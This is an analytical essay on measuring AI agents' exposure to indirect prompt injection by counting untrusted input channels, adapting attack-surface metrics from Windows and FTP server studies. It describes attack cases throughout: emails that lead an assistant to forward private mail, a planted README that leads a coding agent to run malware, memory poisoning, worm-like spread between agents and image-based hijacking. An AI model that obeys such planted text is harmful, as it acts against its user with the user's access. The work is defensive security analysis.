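# Counting untrusted input channels as a measure of attack surface for AI agents

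## Agents, untrusted input and attack surfaces

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools might search the web, open a mailbox or run code. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, because anyone can email the inbox it watches or publish a web page that it may later fetch. If a stranger writes instructions into that material, the agent may carry them out with its user's access and in its user's name. A system's *attack surface* is the set of ways an attacker can put data into it or get data out of it, and software security has a formal metric for this. A much simpler candidate for agents is the number of routes by which untrusted text gets in. Whether that number is a useful measure of risk depends on what happens to the text afterwards.

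### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

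An agent's prompt mostly grows as it works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page fetched at step three is still there at step forty. It also stays there for the user's next request, because Codex resends the conversation so far. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, so when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin describes this step as a way to save space, not as a filter for untrusted text.

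A language model receives all its input, including the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email, as a single stream of tokens (word fragments). Labels in the stream mark each item's role and priority. The operator's instructions rank above the user's, and developers train models to use tool results as information and not to obey them. In their survey *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) draw a trust boundary where web pages, emails and uploaded documents enter this stream, and they advise developers to treat whatever crosses it as hostile.

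Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent, either from the user's own machine or as a remote service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host, the application the user runs, keeps the full conversation and gathers context from all the servers. This isolation limits what one server can learn about another, but it does not keep their texts apart once the host passes them to the same model.

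### Indirect prompt injection

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises a user's mail and can send replies. An attacker sends the user a spam email that tells the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of new messages, the program fetches them and adds them to the prompt, including the spam, and the model then calls the send-email tool. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the assistant.

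*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads as data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that clicks and types as its user would. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

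Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database the command and the values separately, so that it can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models. He points out that a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and that the operator's rule and the stranger's sentence enter this prediction in the same way. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on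 the outsider's behalf.

The role labels are supposed to supply the missing separation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well they do so in four open models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on the activations. The team then applied the classifier to messages that real users had written to chatbots, relabelled as tool output. If labels governed how the models represent text, the classifier should have classed these messages as "tool". Instead, it gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" at most 20%. The models represented text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even when it was labelled as tool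 output.

The same team then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it was summarising a web page. They kept the command fixed and varied only the wording around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the classifier rated the command least user-like to 70% when it rated the command most user-like. Some of those wordings may also work for other reasons, and the four models were mid-sized, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models. But the pattern fits David C's account fairly well.

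However, in another of the team's experiments, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having learned what common attacks look like, which helps less against new phrasings. Developers can also mark outside text with delimiters or add a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary". The model's resistance is therefore of unknown strength and not guaranteed. If it were guaranteed, there would be little point in counting the places where hostile text gets in.

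(Untrusted text can do harm without containing any instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the case of a paper full of praise for itself, which tilts an agent that is reviewing it. The agent obeys nobody in particular and still comes to the wrong verdict.)

### Channels, sources and sinks

A *channel* is a route by which content enters the agent's context, such as an inbox, a web fetch or a file folder. Content is *untrusted* if someone other than the user or operator can write or alter it, and an untrusted channel is one that can carry such content. Each route counts once, however many messages it carries, so an inbox holding ten thousand emails is one channel. Some such unit is necessary because there is no obvious limit to the places where an attacker can leave text. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never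 be fully solved* lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any website.

Most outside content reaches the model as *tool output*, what a tool returns when the agent calls it. A *tool description* tells the model what a tool does, and the program puts it into the prompt before the model calls any tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server supplies both. The protocol's overview advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so tool descriptions are a possible untrusted input channel too.

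A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters, and a *sink* is an action that can do harm, such as sending email or running code. For Email-Bot, the inbox is a source and the send-email tool is a sink. Dehghantanha gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to find a popular Python project and set it up. The agent reads the project's introductory file, and a line inserted by an attacker leads it to download and run a malicious program. The file is the source and the command line is the sink. Without a command line, the agent could still read the file but could not run the program.

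### Counting compared with attacking

Testers can measure an agent's vulnerability directly by attacking it and reporting the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test attacks in which the attacker achieves the goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario had one place where the attacker could write, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no hint of it. ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

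These numbers are expensive to collect and need careful reading. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants chose to submit for judging. Because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen in the world. The results also go out of date quickly as attacks and models change, so the organisers plan to repeat the competition every quarter.

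A developer can count an agent's untrusted input channels from its configuration, before anyone has used the agent and without writing any attacks. The count does not depend on how skilled the testers are.

The count also responds to small changes in design. Suppose that closing one channel would lower an agent's true ASR from 3% to 2.5%. With 1,000 independent attempts before the change and 1,000 after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a test of that size would probably miss the improvement. The count would drop by one immediately. The main difficulty is that it would also drop by one if the closed channel were harmless.

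### The office assistant

As an example, an *office assistant* agent reads four channels: its user's inbox, web pages, a set of shared files and one group chat. It has access to the user's private mail and files, and it can take two actions that might do harm, sending email and editing files. People other than the user can write to all four channels, so the agent's plain count of untrusted input channels is four.

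Its owner might want a measure for any of three jobs, and they ask for quite different things.

The count is easiest to use when comparing two versions of the same agent. If a new version drops the group chat and changes nothing else, the count goes from four to three, and the new version is very unlikely to be more exposed to injection than the old one. The comparison is less reliable when the versions differ in more than one way. A version that replaces the shared files with a calendar still has four channels, but the people who can write to the calendar may be a very different group from those who can edit the files.

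Ranking the channels to decide which one to remove is harder, because removing any of the four leaves a count of three. A ranking has to weight each channel by who can write to it, how often attacks through it succeed, and what the agent can do after reading it. It also has to account for what the user loses, since an office assistant that cannot read the inbox is safer but nearly useless.

The most ambitious use of a channel count is to estimate the chance of compromise over a period such as a year. Getting from a count of four to a probability takes information that no list of channels contains. The chance depends heavily on the model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the most vulnerable model had 17 times the ASR of the least vulnerable. It also depends on how many times the attacker tries. At an ASR of 0.5%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 200 independent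 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and nobody knows how many the office assistant would face.

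## How software security measures an attack surface

In January 2002 Microsoft started a company-wide programme to make its software more secure, and it needed a way to tell whether the programme was working. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting *attack opportunities*, meaning features that attackers are especially likely to use, such as an open network connection or an enabled guest account. A feature counts whether or not anyone knows of a bug in it. Howard and colleagues found fault with two other measures. Counting the bugs that engineers find in each version of Windows misses the bugs nobody has found yet, and it gives a trivial bug as much weight as a disastrous one. Counting how often each version appears in published vulnerability reports takes no account of how the owner of a particular machine has set it up.

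A count of an agent's untrusted input channels is the same sort of measure, so the problems that came up with Windows are relevant to it.

### Attack opportunities in Windows

Howard and colleagues sort attack opportunities along three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. A flaw that Microsoft patched in February 2002 illustrates them. The Windows component that displays web pages mishandled embedded objects longer than 512 bytes and could run code hidden inside them. That component is the *target*, the part of the system the attacker wants to control. The browser that passes it the page is an *enabler*. The page travels over a *channel*, here a connection to the attacker's web server, under the rules of a *protocol*. *Access rights* determine what the attacker can do afterwards, and here the hidden code ran with the user's rights.

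Microsoft's mail program, Outlook Express, used the same component to display formatted email, so an attacker could also reach the flaw by sending a message. This attack used a different enabler and connection to reach the same bug in the same target. An agent that reads both email and web pages is similar, with the language model as the shared component.

Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, had already advised people to install only the features they need, because this leaves less code open to future attack. Howard's *relative attack surface quotient* (RASQ) puts a number on the result. The original list has 17 kinds of feature, and Pincus and Wing added three more for technologies that run code embedded in web pages and emails. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total:

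$$\text{RASQ} = \sum_{t} \sum_{i} w(t_i)$$

where $t$ runs over the kinds of feature and $i$ over the instances of each kind. An open socket (an endpoint for network traffic) adds 1.0. A named pipe, another way for programs to exchange data, adds only 0.8 because attackers generally cannot reach it over the internet. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. An enabled account adds 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is a guest account. A machine with two sockets, one default service with administrator rights and one guest account would therefore score 2.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 5.7.

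Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3, and Windows 2000, which had the web server on by default, scored 342.2. Howard and colleagues then followed Microsoft's security checklists, disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, and the scores fell to 395.4 and 305.1. The Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down in this way, which is encouraging but anecdotal evidence.

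Howard and colleagues are wary of the total because it adds up things with different units. Suppose one system has ten open sockets and no weakly protected shared folders, and another has ten such folders and no open sockets. With equal weights, their totals would be identical, although the two systems are open to different attacks. The team prefers to compare versions of a system one kind of feature at a time, and warns against comparing Windows with Linux because both the relevant features and the threats differ. A low score may also rise over time as owners turn features on.

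RASQ also adds up sockets and services separately, so a socket owned by a service with administrator rights scores the same as one owned by an ordinary user's program. This is a serious gap in a measure of input channels, because much of the risk depends on what data can reach from where it enters.

### Entry points, exit points and stored data

When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the weights, so they gave every feature the same one. The list of features was also a problem, because it came from past attacks and took an expert to draw up. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011), they replace the list with definitions that apply to any program.

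Many attacks either send data into a program or get data out of it. A program consists largely of *methods*, named blocks of code that each do a particular job. A method that receives data from outside is an *entry point*, and a method that sends data out is an *exit point*. In a web server, the method that accepts a visitor's login details is a direct entry point. If it passes the details to another method that checks the password, that second method is an indirect entry point, even though no visitor can call it.

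*Channels* in this framework are connections such as sockets and pipes. The term has a broader meaning when it refers to an agent's inbox or group chat.

*Untrusted data items* are stored items, such as files, cookies and database records, that both the program and the attacker can access. Counting them covers attacks that are spread out over time. An attacker can write to a file today and disconnect, and the program may read it next week. Data that passes through in a single exchange does not need its own category, because the measure already counts the entry point that receives it.

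The attack surface is then a triple $\langle M, C, I \rangle$, where $M$ is the set of entry and exit points, $C$ the set of channels and $I$ the set of untrusted data items. One system has a larger attack surface than another if it has everything in the other's three sets and at least one more item in any of them. Manadhata and Wing prove that the system with the larger surface has more potential attacks, provided the two systems are otherwise alike and operate in the same environment.

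This theorem is weaker than it sounds because a "potential attack" is any run of the system in which data crosses its boundary, whether or not the run harms anyone. An extra entry point therefore produces extra potential attacks almost by definition. The theorem supports removing features that nobody needs, but it does not help compare two systems when each has something the other lacks.

### The damage potential-effort ratio

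To compare such systems, Manadhata and Wing weight each method, channel and data item by a *damage potential-effort ratio*:

$$\text{der} = \frac{\text{damage potential}}{\text{effort}}$$

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do with the item. Effort is the work required to get the access rights needed to use it.

An analyst estimates damage potential and effort from attributes that are fairly easy to look up. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a stored item's depends on its type, since a file, unlike a Windows registry entry, can contain executable code. Effort depends on access rights for all three, because something only administrators can use takes more effort to exploit than something open to everybody.

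The analyst first ranks the possible levels of each attribute and then gives each level a number. If an attacker could do three times as much damage with one privilege level as with another, its number should be three times as large. The measurement consists of three sums:

$$\Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} \text{der}(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} \text{der}(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} \text{der}(d) \Big\rangle$$

Keeping the sums separate means that sockets are not added to files, as they would be in RASQ. Choosing the numbers is still subjective, and Manadhata and Wing see no way to automate it.

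### Two file servers compared

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied the method to ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two open-source programs for transferring files over a network. They searched the source code for methods that call any of a fixed list of standard input and output functions. They also watched both programs run to see which connections each opened and which files each used. They had no tool for tracing indirect entry points, so they counted only direct entry and exit points, which understates both attack surfaces.

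Methods that run as root, the Unix administrator account that can do almost anything, got a damage potential of 5. Methods that run under ProFTPD's special account, which can reach every file on the server, got 4, and those with the rights of an ordinary logged-in user got 3. The effort score was 5 for a method that only root can call, 3 for one that requires a login, and 1 for one open to guests or strangers. A root method that strangers can call therefore contributes 5/1 = 5 to the total, while one that only root can call contributes 5/5 = 1.

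| Server | Method runs as | Who can call it | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root | root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.0 |
| ProFTPD | root | logged-in user | 25 | 5/3 | 41.7 |
| ProFTPD | root | anyone | 27 | 5/1 | 135.0 |
| ProFTPD | special account | logged-in user | 10 | 4/3 | 13.3 |
| ProFTPD | special account | anyone | 29 | 4/1 | 116.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | logged-in user | 11 | 5/3 | 18.3 |
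| Wu-FTPD | root | anyone | 39 | 5/1 | 195.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | logged-in user | 14 | 3/3 | 14.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | anyone | 55 | 3/1 | 165.0 |

The methods of ProFTPD add up to 322.0 and those of Wu-FTPD to 392.3. (The published triple gives 312.99 for ProFTPD, but this seems to be a slip, since the counts and weights in the same paper come to 322. The order is the same either way.)

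On channels the servers tie. Each opens one network connection that anyone can use, for a score of 1/1 = 1.

The only stored items that either server uses are files, so they all have the same damage potential, 1. Each file counts twice, once for who can read it and once for who can write to it. ProFTPD has 12 such entries that require root access, 18 that require the special account and 12 that are open to everybody, which gives 12/5 + 18/4 + 12/1 = 18.9. Wu-FTPD has 23 that require root, 12 that require a login and 9 that are open to everybody, which gives 23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.6. The complete measurements are:

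- ProFTPD: ⟨322.0, 1.0, 18.9⟩
- Wu-FTPD: ⟨392.3, 1.0, 17.6⟩

ProFTPD has the smaller attack surface on methods, and Wu-FTPD has the smaller one on data. Manadhata and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the buyer. ProFTPD suits a buyer who mainly fears that an attacker will gain administrator rights, and Wu-FTPD suits one who mainly cares about the safety of the stored files. Wu-FTPD has more file entries than ProFTPD (44 against 42) but fewer that everybody can use, so a plain count would wrongly make ProFTPD look better on data.

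Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, tested how far these results depend on the weights by repeating the calculation with wider and narrower gaps between the levels. ProFTPD had the larger surface on data every time, but the order on methods could change. With root at 7 and an ordinary user at 3, Wu-FTPD had the larger methods total, in one case by 444.6 to 349.7. With root at 37, ProFTPD's special account at 20 and an ordinary user still at 3, ProFTPD had the larger total, in one case by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. No change to the effort values could reverse the order in either setting.

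Manadhata and colleagues recommend a moderate gap between privilege levels, so that both privilege and access rights affect the outcome. This convention is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a moderate gap reflects the real difference in damage.

Channels were easier to compare. The researchers also measured two mail servers, and in both pairs the servers either opened the same channels or one opened all of the other's channels plus one more. A plain count is enough to rank two systems in such cases.

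### What the metric leaves out

The measurement does not depend on code quality, so a program can have a large attack surface and few bugs, or the reverse. Howard's reason in *Attack Surface* for measuring exposure separately is that code quality is very important but most code eventually fails, so developers should also limit how much of it untrusted users can reach.

Known bugs do not enter the calculation either. In ordinary risk analysis, the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability times its consequence, $\sum p(e)\,C(e)$. Manadhata and Wing treat the damage potential-effort ratio as the consequence, and the probability as the chance that a method contains an exploitable bug. This chance is very hard to estimate, so they set it to 1 for every method, channel and data item. The metric therefore allows for undiscovered bugs, but it gives two programs with the same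 entry points and permissions the same score, even if one was written in a weekend and the other has been carefully tested for years.

The measure also leaves out the attacker's skill, computing power and tools. It counts only access rights as effort, so the score is the same whether the attacker is an amateur with a downloaded script or a government agency. Developers can therefore measure a design without guessing who will attack it, which is also much of the appeal of counting an agent's channels.

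Manadhata and Wing point out another problem with simply adding the ratios. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a system with one entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first seems safer. They do not expect such extremes when the systems are similar, which is probably right for two FTP servers.

### Scoring the office assistant

The office assistant's tools for fetching mail, web pages, shared files and chat messages are direct entry points. Its tools for sending email and editing files are exit points. The web fetch tool is also an exit point, because each request sends a web address, which can contain data, to a server that a stranger may run.

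The emails, pages, files and chat messages are untrusted data items, and attacks through them can involve delayed entry. An attacker using a colleague's compromised account can add text to a shared file on Monday, and the assistant may read it on Friday during an unrelated task. The assistant might also store the attacker's text. If a hostile email gets it to copy a paragraph into a shared file, the paragraph will still be there after the user has deleted the email. Each of the four routes therefore involves both a tool and a store of text, so adding the methods score to the data score would count each route twice.

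Under Manadhata and Wing's definition, a version without the group chat has a smaller attack surface, and this comparison doesn't require weights. The definition cannot rank a version that replaces the shared files with a calendar against the original, because each has something the other lacks.

Indirect entry points are less informative for agents. In an ordinary program, outside data may reach the password checker but not the code that draws the menus. In an agent, everything ends up in one prompt, so once the agent has read one email, every tool it uses afterwards is an indirect entry point.

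Suppose an analyst scores the four direct entry points with the numbers from the FTP comparison. All four feed an assistant that acts with its user's rights, so each gets a damage potential of 3. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, so the effort for each is 1. Editing the shared files or posting in the group chat requires an account that somebody has to grant, so the effort for each is 3. The total score is 3/1 + 3/1 + 3/3 + 3/3 = 8. Removing the inbox would reduce it to 5, and removing the group chat would reduce it to 7. The plain count would fall from four to three in either case.

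The ranking is plausible, but damage potential contributes nothing to it. Because every channel ends in the same model with the same tools, the damage potential $D$ is the same throughout, and the score is just

$$D \sum_{c} \frac{1}{e_c}$$

where $e_c$ is the effort for channel $c$. Taking away the send-email tool would lower $D$ for all four channels at once. That is a real improvement, and the plain count would miss it, but it does not help the owner choose between the inbox and the chat. If outsiders could write to the files and the chat as easily as to the inbox, every $e_c$ would be 1 and the score would be $4D$, the plain count times a constant.

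Similar doubts came up long before AI agents. Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 Linux administrators, and a quarter disagreed that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential. They thought the damage depends on the methods that process the data. In the office assistant, the model processes the data from every channel.

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing describe a comparable problem at SAP, a business-software company. All the code on the platform they studied ran with the same privilege, so they weighted each method by the source of its input instead. SAP's engineers had already rated the severity of possible attacks, and from these ratings the team derived weights of 1 for data from other systems, 18 for stored data and 35 for values that a caller passes in directly. An agent's developer could rate the inbox, the web, the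 files and the chat in the same way, but the worst outcome would be much the same for all four, because an attacker can use text in any of them to try to trigger the same tools. The ratings would differ mainly in how likely an attack is to work, which damage potential does not measure.

The effort term is harder to apply to AI agents. Access rights approximate an attacker's effort fairly well when the hard part is getting into a privileged account. But writing to an inbox requires no access rights, and the hard part is finding wording that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions, as Ye and colleagues' experiment showed. On the web, the attacker also has to get the assistant to visit the right page, and access rights don't measure either kind of effort.

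The assumption that everything is exploitable means something different for the assistant than for an FTP server. For the server, it means that there is a separate undiscovered bug behind each entry point. The assistant's four channels share one model, so a phrasing that works in an email may well work in the chat, and training the model to resist it may protect both. Similarly, one repair to the display component in the Windows flaw of 2002 closed the routes through both the browser and the mail program. Developers have no equally complete repair for prompt injection, so assuming a weakness behind every channel is, if anything, more realistic for the assistant than for an FTP server. However, the assumption also treats all four channels as equally easy to exploit, and the metric doesn't account for the possibility that the model resists instructions in a web page better than instructions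 in an email.

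## What to count as an untrusted channel

The number of untrusted channels an agent has depends on what is counted. The office assistant has four if its inbox, the web, its shared files and its group chat each count once. Suppose it gets its tools from three MCP servers, one for mail and files, one for the web and one for the chat. Counting servers then gives three. Counting tools gives seven if mail, files and the web each have a search tool and a reading tool, and the chat has a single tool for recent messages. Counting the people who could write to the assistant gives no usable number, because anyone can send an email.

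### Servers, tools, sources, authors and fields

Counting tools is easy to automate but gives erratic results. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) took a census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. The server of Bright Data, a company that collects web data, has 18 tools that bring in outside text. An agent with that server would score 18 and an agent with one general-purpose web fetcher would score 1, although a stranger's page could reach either of them. The count can also be too low. One tool in the census, unified_search, covers Google Scholar, Google's web search and YouTube but counts once.

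Data sources are a steadier unit, but they can hide differences between authors. One email tool delivers mail from colleagues and from strangers. Three chat applications might reasonably be one channel if the same 20 colleagues use all of them, since an outsider gains little from the second and third. If one of the three admits guests from customers' firms, it deserves its own entry. (There is a case for counting three either way, because an attacker who steals a password for one application gets a foothold only there, and three applications mean three passwords to steal.)

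The smallest unit to count is a single field. An email has a sender's name, a subject line, a body and perhaps attachments, and the sender controls all of them. Web pages also have fields that human visitors never see. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. About 70% of the instructions they found were in places that browsers do not display, such as HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with a page) and comments in the page's code. A header counts as a channel only if the program around the model passes it on, and a program that reduces each page to plain text does not. Fewer fields are not always safer, though. The 13 models in the same study followed planted instructions more often in plain text than in full page code.

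The data source is probably the best unit to count for most purposes, because an owner can disconnect it. It makes sense to count a source as two when different people can write to different parts of it and the agent's software can keep those parts separate.

### Kinds of channel

All four of the office assistant's channels deliver content as tool output. Some agents also have other kinds of channels, including some that are easy to overlook because the agent never requests the text.

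Tool descriptions count as untrusted channels, as do the schemas that list the inputs each tool accepts. An attacker who can alter one of these does not have to wait for the agent to open anything. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes attackers planting instructions in either the data or the tools that a model uses. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds registries, the catalogues where agents or their developers look for tools.

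Retrieved documents come from a store that the operator prepares in advance. An indexer cuts the documents into passages, and a retriever picks the passages that best match a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker has to get a document into the store and make it match users' questions.

Some agents keep a long-term memory of past work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, describes an attack called MINJA on a memory that several users share. The attacker has no permission to write to the memory and only asks the agent ordinary-looking questions. The agent stores its own records of these exchanges and later retrieves them while working for someone else. An owner who checked only the memory's access permissions would conclude that no outsider could write to it.

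Files the agent wrote earlier work in much the same way. Dehghantanha describes attacks that use one tool to write text that another tool later reads, with each step looking harmless on its own. Messages from other agents can also pass on a stranger's text, because the sending agent may have just read a hostile web page. Shahriar and colleagues include one such attack, in which an instruction copies itself from agent to agent like a worm.

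Images are an untrusted channel for agents that work from screenshots. In one experiment in the same survey, an altered patch in a desktop wallpaper or a social media picture hijacked an agent that captured it in a screenshot during an unrelated task. A text filter cannot catch this attack because the image contains no text.

Memory, old files and other agents' messages should be counted separately, even though they mostly carry text that first came in somewhere else, because disconnecting the inbox does not erase what the agent has already copied from it. If the office assistant gained a memory, its count should go from four to five, although nobody new could write to the assistant. The count of four assumes that the owner has good reason to trust the three servers' tool descriptions.

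### Eight entry points or ten surfaces

Published lists of these kinds of channel differ. Shahriar and colleagues sort attacks by eight entry points, and Dehghantanha marks ten numbered attack surfaces on a diagram of an agent. The table pairs each entry point with the nearest surface.

| Entry point (Shahriar and colleagues) | Nearest surface (Dehghantanha) |
|---|---|
| User's query | User input |
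| System prompt | None |
| Retrieved document | Retrieved content, indexer, retriever |
| Observation of the environment | Retrieved content, file input and output |
| Tool response | Retrieved content |
| Message from another agent | None |
| Persistent memory | Long-term memory |
| Output of the agent's own reflection | None |
| None | Tool-call serialisation, sandbox boundary, scope of API tokens, audit and telemetry |

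Much of the disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. Shahriar and colleagues list the places where an attacker's text can enter. Dehghantanha lists the places where security can fail, which also include serialisation (turning the model's request into a command), the sandbox that isolates the agent's running code, and the permissions attached to its API tokens (access keys). These affect what an attacker can do after the text has entered, so counting them as input channels would inflate the total. Dehghantanha also splits the document store into an indexer and a retriever, which is useful for someone defending the store, but an attacker's document passes through both along a single route.

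Some agents read telemetry, the logs that a system keeps about itself, to diagnose faults. For these agents, telemetry is an input channel as well as an output, and Shahriar and colleagues cite an attack that planted instructions in it. Because other agents don't read telemetry, no fixed list of channel types is right for every agent.

The ten surfaces omit messages between agents, but Dehghantanha's separate table of attack vectors includes them, so even a single paper can contain two different counts. Neither list has an entry for tool descriptions. Shahriar and colleagues classify attacks on them under tool responses, although the agent reads a description before it calls the tool. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) uses only two delivery routes. In the direct route, the attacker talks to the model as its user. In the indirect route, the attacker's text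 sits in a website, document, local file or tool definition. A count of untrusted channels in effect subdivides the indirect route.

The office assistant's four channels count as one entry point on the first list if everything arrives as tool responses, or two if the shared files come through a document store. On the second list, they count as two surfaces, retrieved content and files. Comparing one agent's score on the first list with another's on the second would be meaningless.

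The amount of research on an entry point is also a poor guide to its importance. Of the 74 attack papers that Shahriar and colleagues could assign to an entry point in their survey, 57% use the user's query or the system prompt. Tool responses appear in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17, messages between agents in five, and the agent's reflection in none. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the focus on conversation to convenience, since a researcher can attack a chat window without building any tools or memory.

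### Who can write to the channel

By the strict definition, all four of the office assistant's channels are untrusted, but so is nearly every other channel in an office. We can distinguish them further by asking who can write to each channel, how hard it is for an outsider to do so, and whether anyone can verify the author.

| Channel | Who can write | Cost to an outsider | What the owner can verify |
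|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone | Finding the address | Often the sending domain |
| Web pages | Any site owner, and visitors who post comments | Publishing a page and getting the assistant to open it | The site, but not who wrote each part |
| Shared files | Anyone with edit access | Getting an invitation or taking over an account | The account that saved the file |
| Group chat | Members | Getting an invitation or taking over an account | The account that posted |

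The inbox and the web are clearly untrusted by this test. The files and the chat fall between trusted and untrusted, depending on how freely people invite others to them.

Verifying an author gives limited protection. Dehghantanha warns that a signature on a document does not make its contents true, and lists as a possible attacker someone who has taken over an email account that the agent relies on. Messages from that account would pass every check on the sender. A browser can verify which site it has reached, but much of the text there may come from other people. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators wrote 80.6% of the planted instructions in their main sample. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. So for roughly one instruction in five, knowing the site would not have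 identified who wrote it.

A shared drive is a harder case because different people can edit different folders. Suppose a drive has 190 files in folders that only employees can edit and ten in a folder that suppliers can edit too. If the assistant searches the whole drive with one tool, the whole drive should count as a channel that suppliers can write to. The small number of supplier files does little to reduce the risk, because a supplier can write a file that matches whatever the user is likely to search for.

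The owner could instead split the drive into two channels and disconnect the suppliers' folder when the assistant doesn't need it. The software has to enforce the split, because listing two folders in a risk register changes nothing if the assistant still searches both. Dehghantanha recommends tagging each stored passage with the access rights of its source, enforcing those rights at every search, and never mixing text from people with different rights in one passage.

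Even a properly enforced split can let outside text through. If an employee saves a supplier's PDF in an employees-only folder, the drive records the employee as the author. Permissions show who saved a file, but someone else often wrote the text. Shahriar and colleagues note the same gap inside agents, which keep no record of where screenshots, downloaded files and tool output came from.

### How often planted instructions occur

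An open channel is a more pressing problem if people are already planting instructions in it. To estimate how often this happens on the web, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, then removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless mentions, partly by hand and partly by grouping similar cases. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

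About one page in 124,000 was affected, or one host in 87,000. Counting pages can give a very different result from counting hosts. In a larger sample that included two internet-scanning services, one instruction appeared on 548 pages of a single host, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues suggest counting hosts when the site's operator wrote the instruction, because one decision can affect thousands of pages. They find page counts more informative for job advertisements and marketplace listings, where each page may have a different author.

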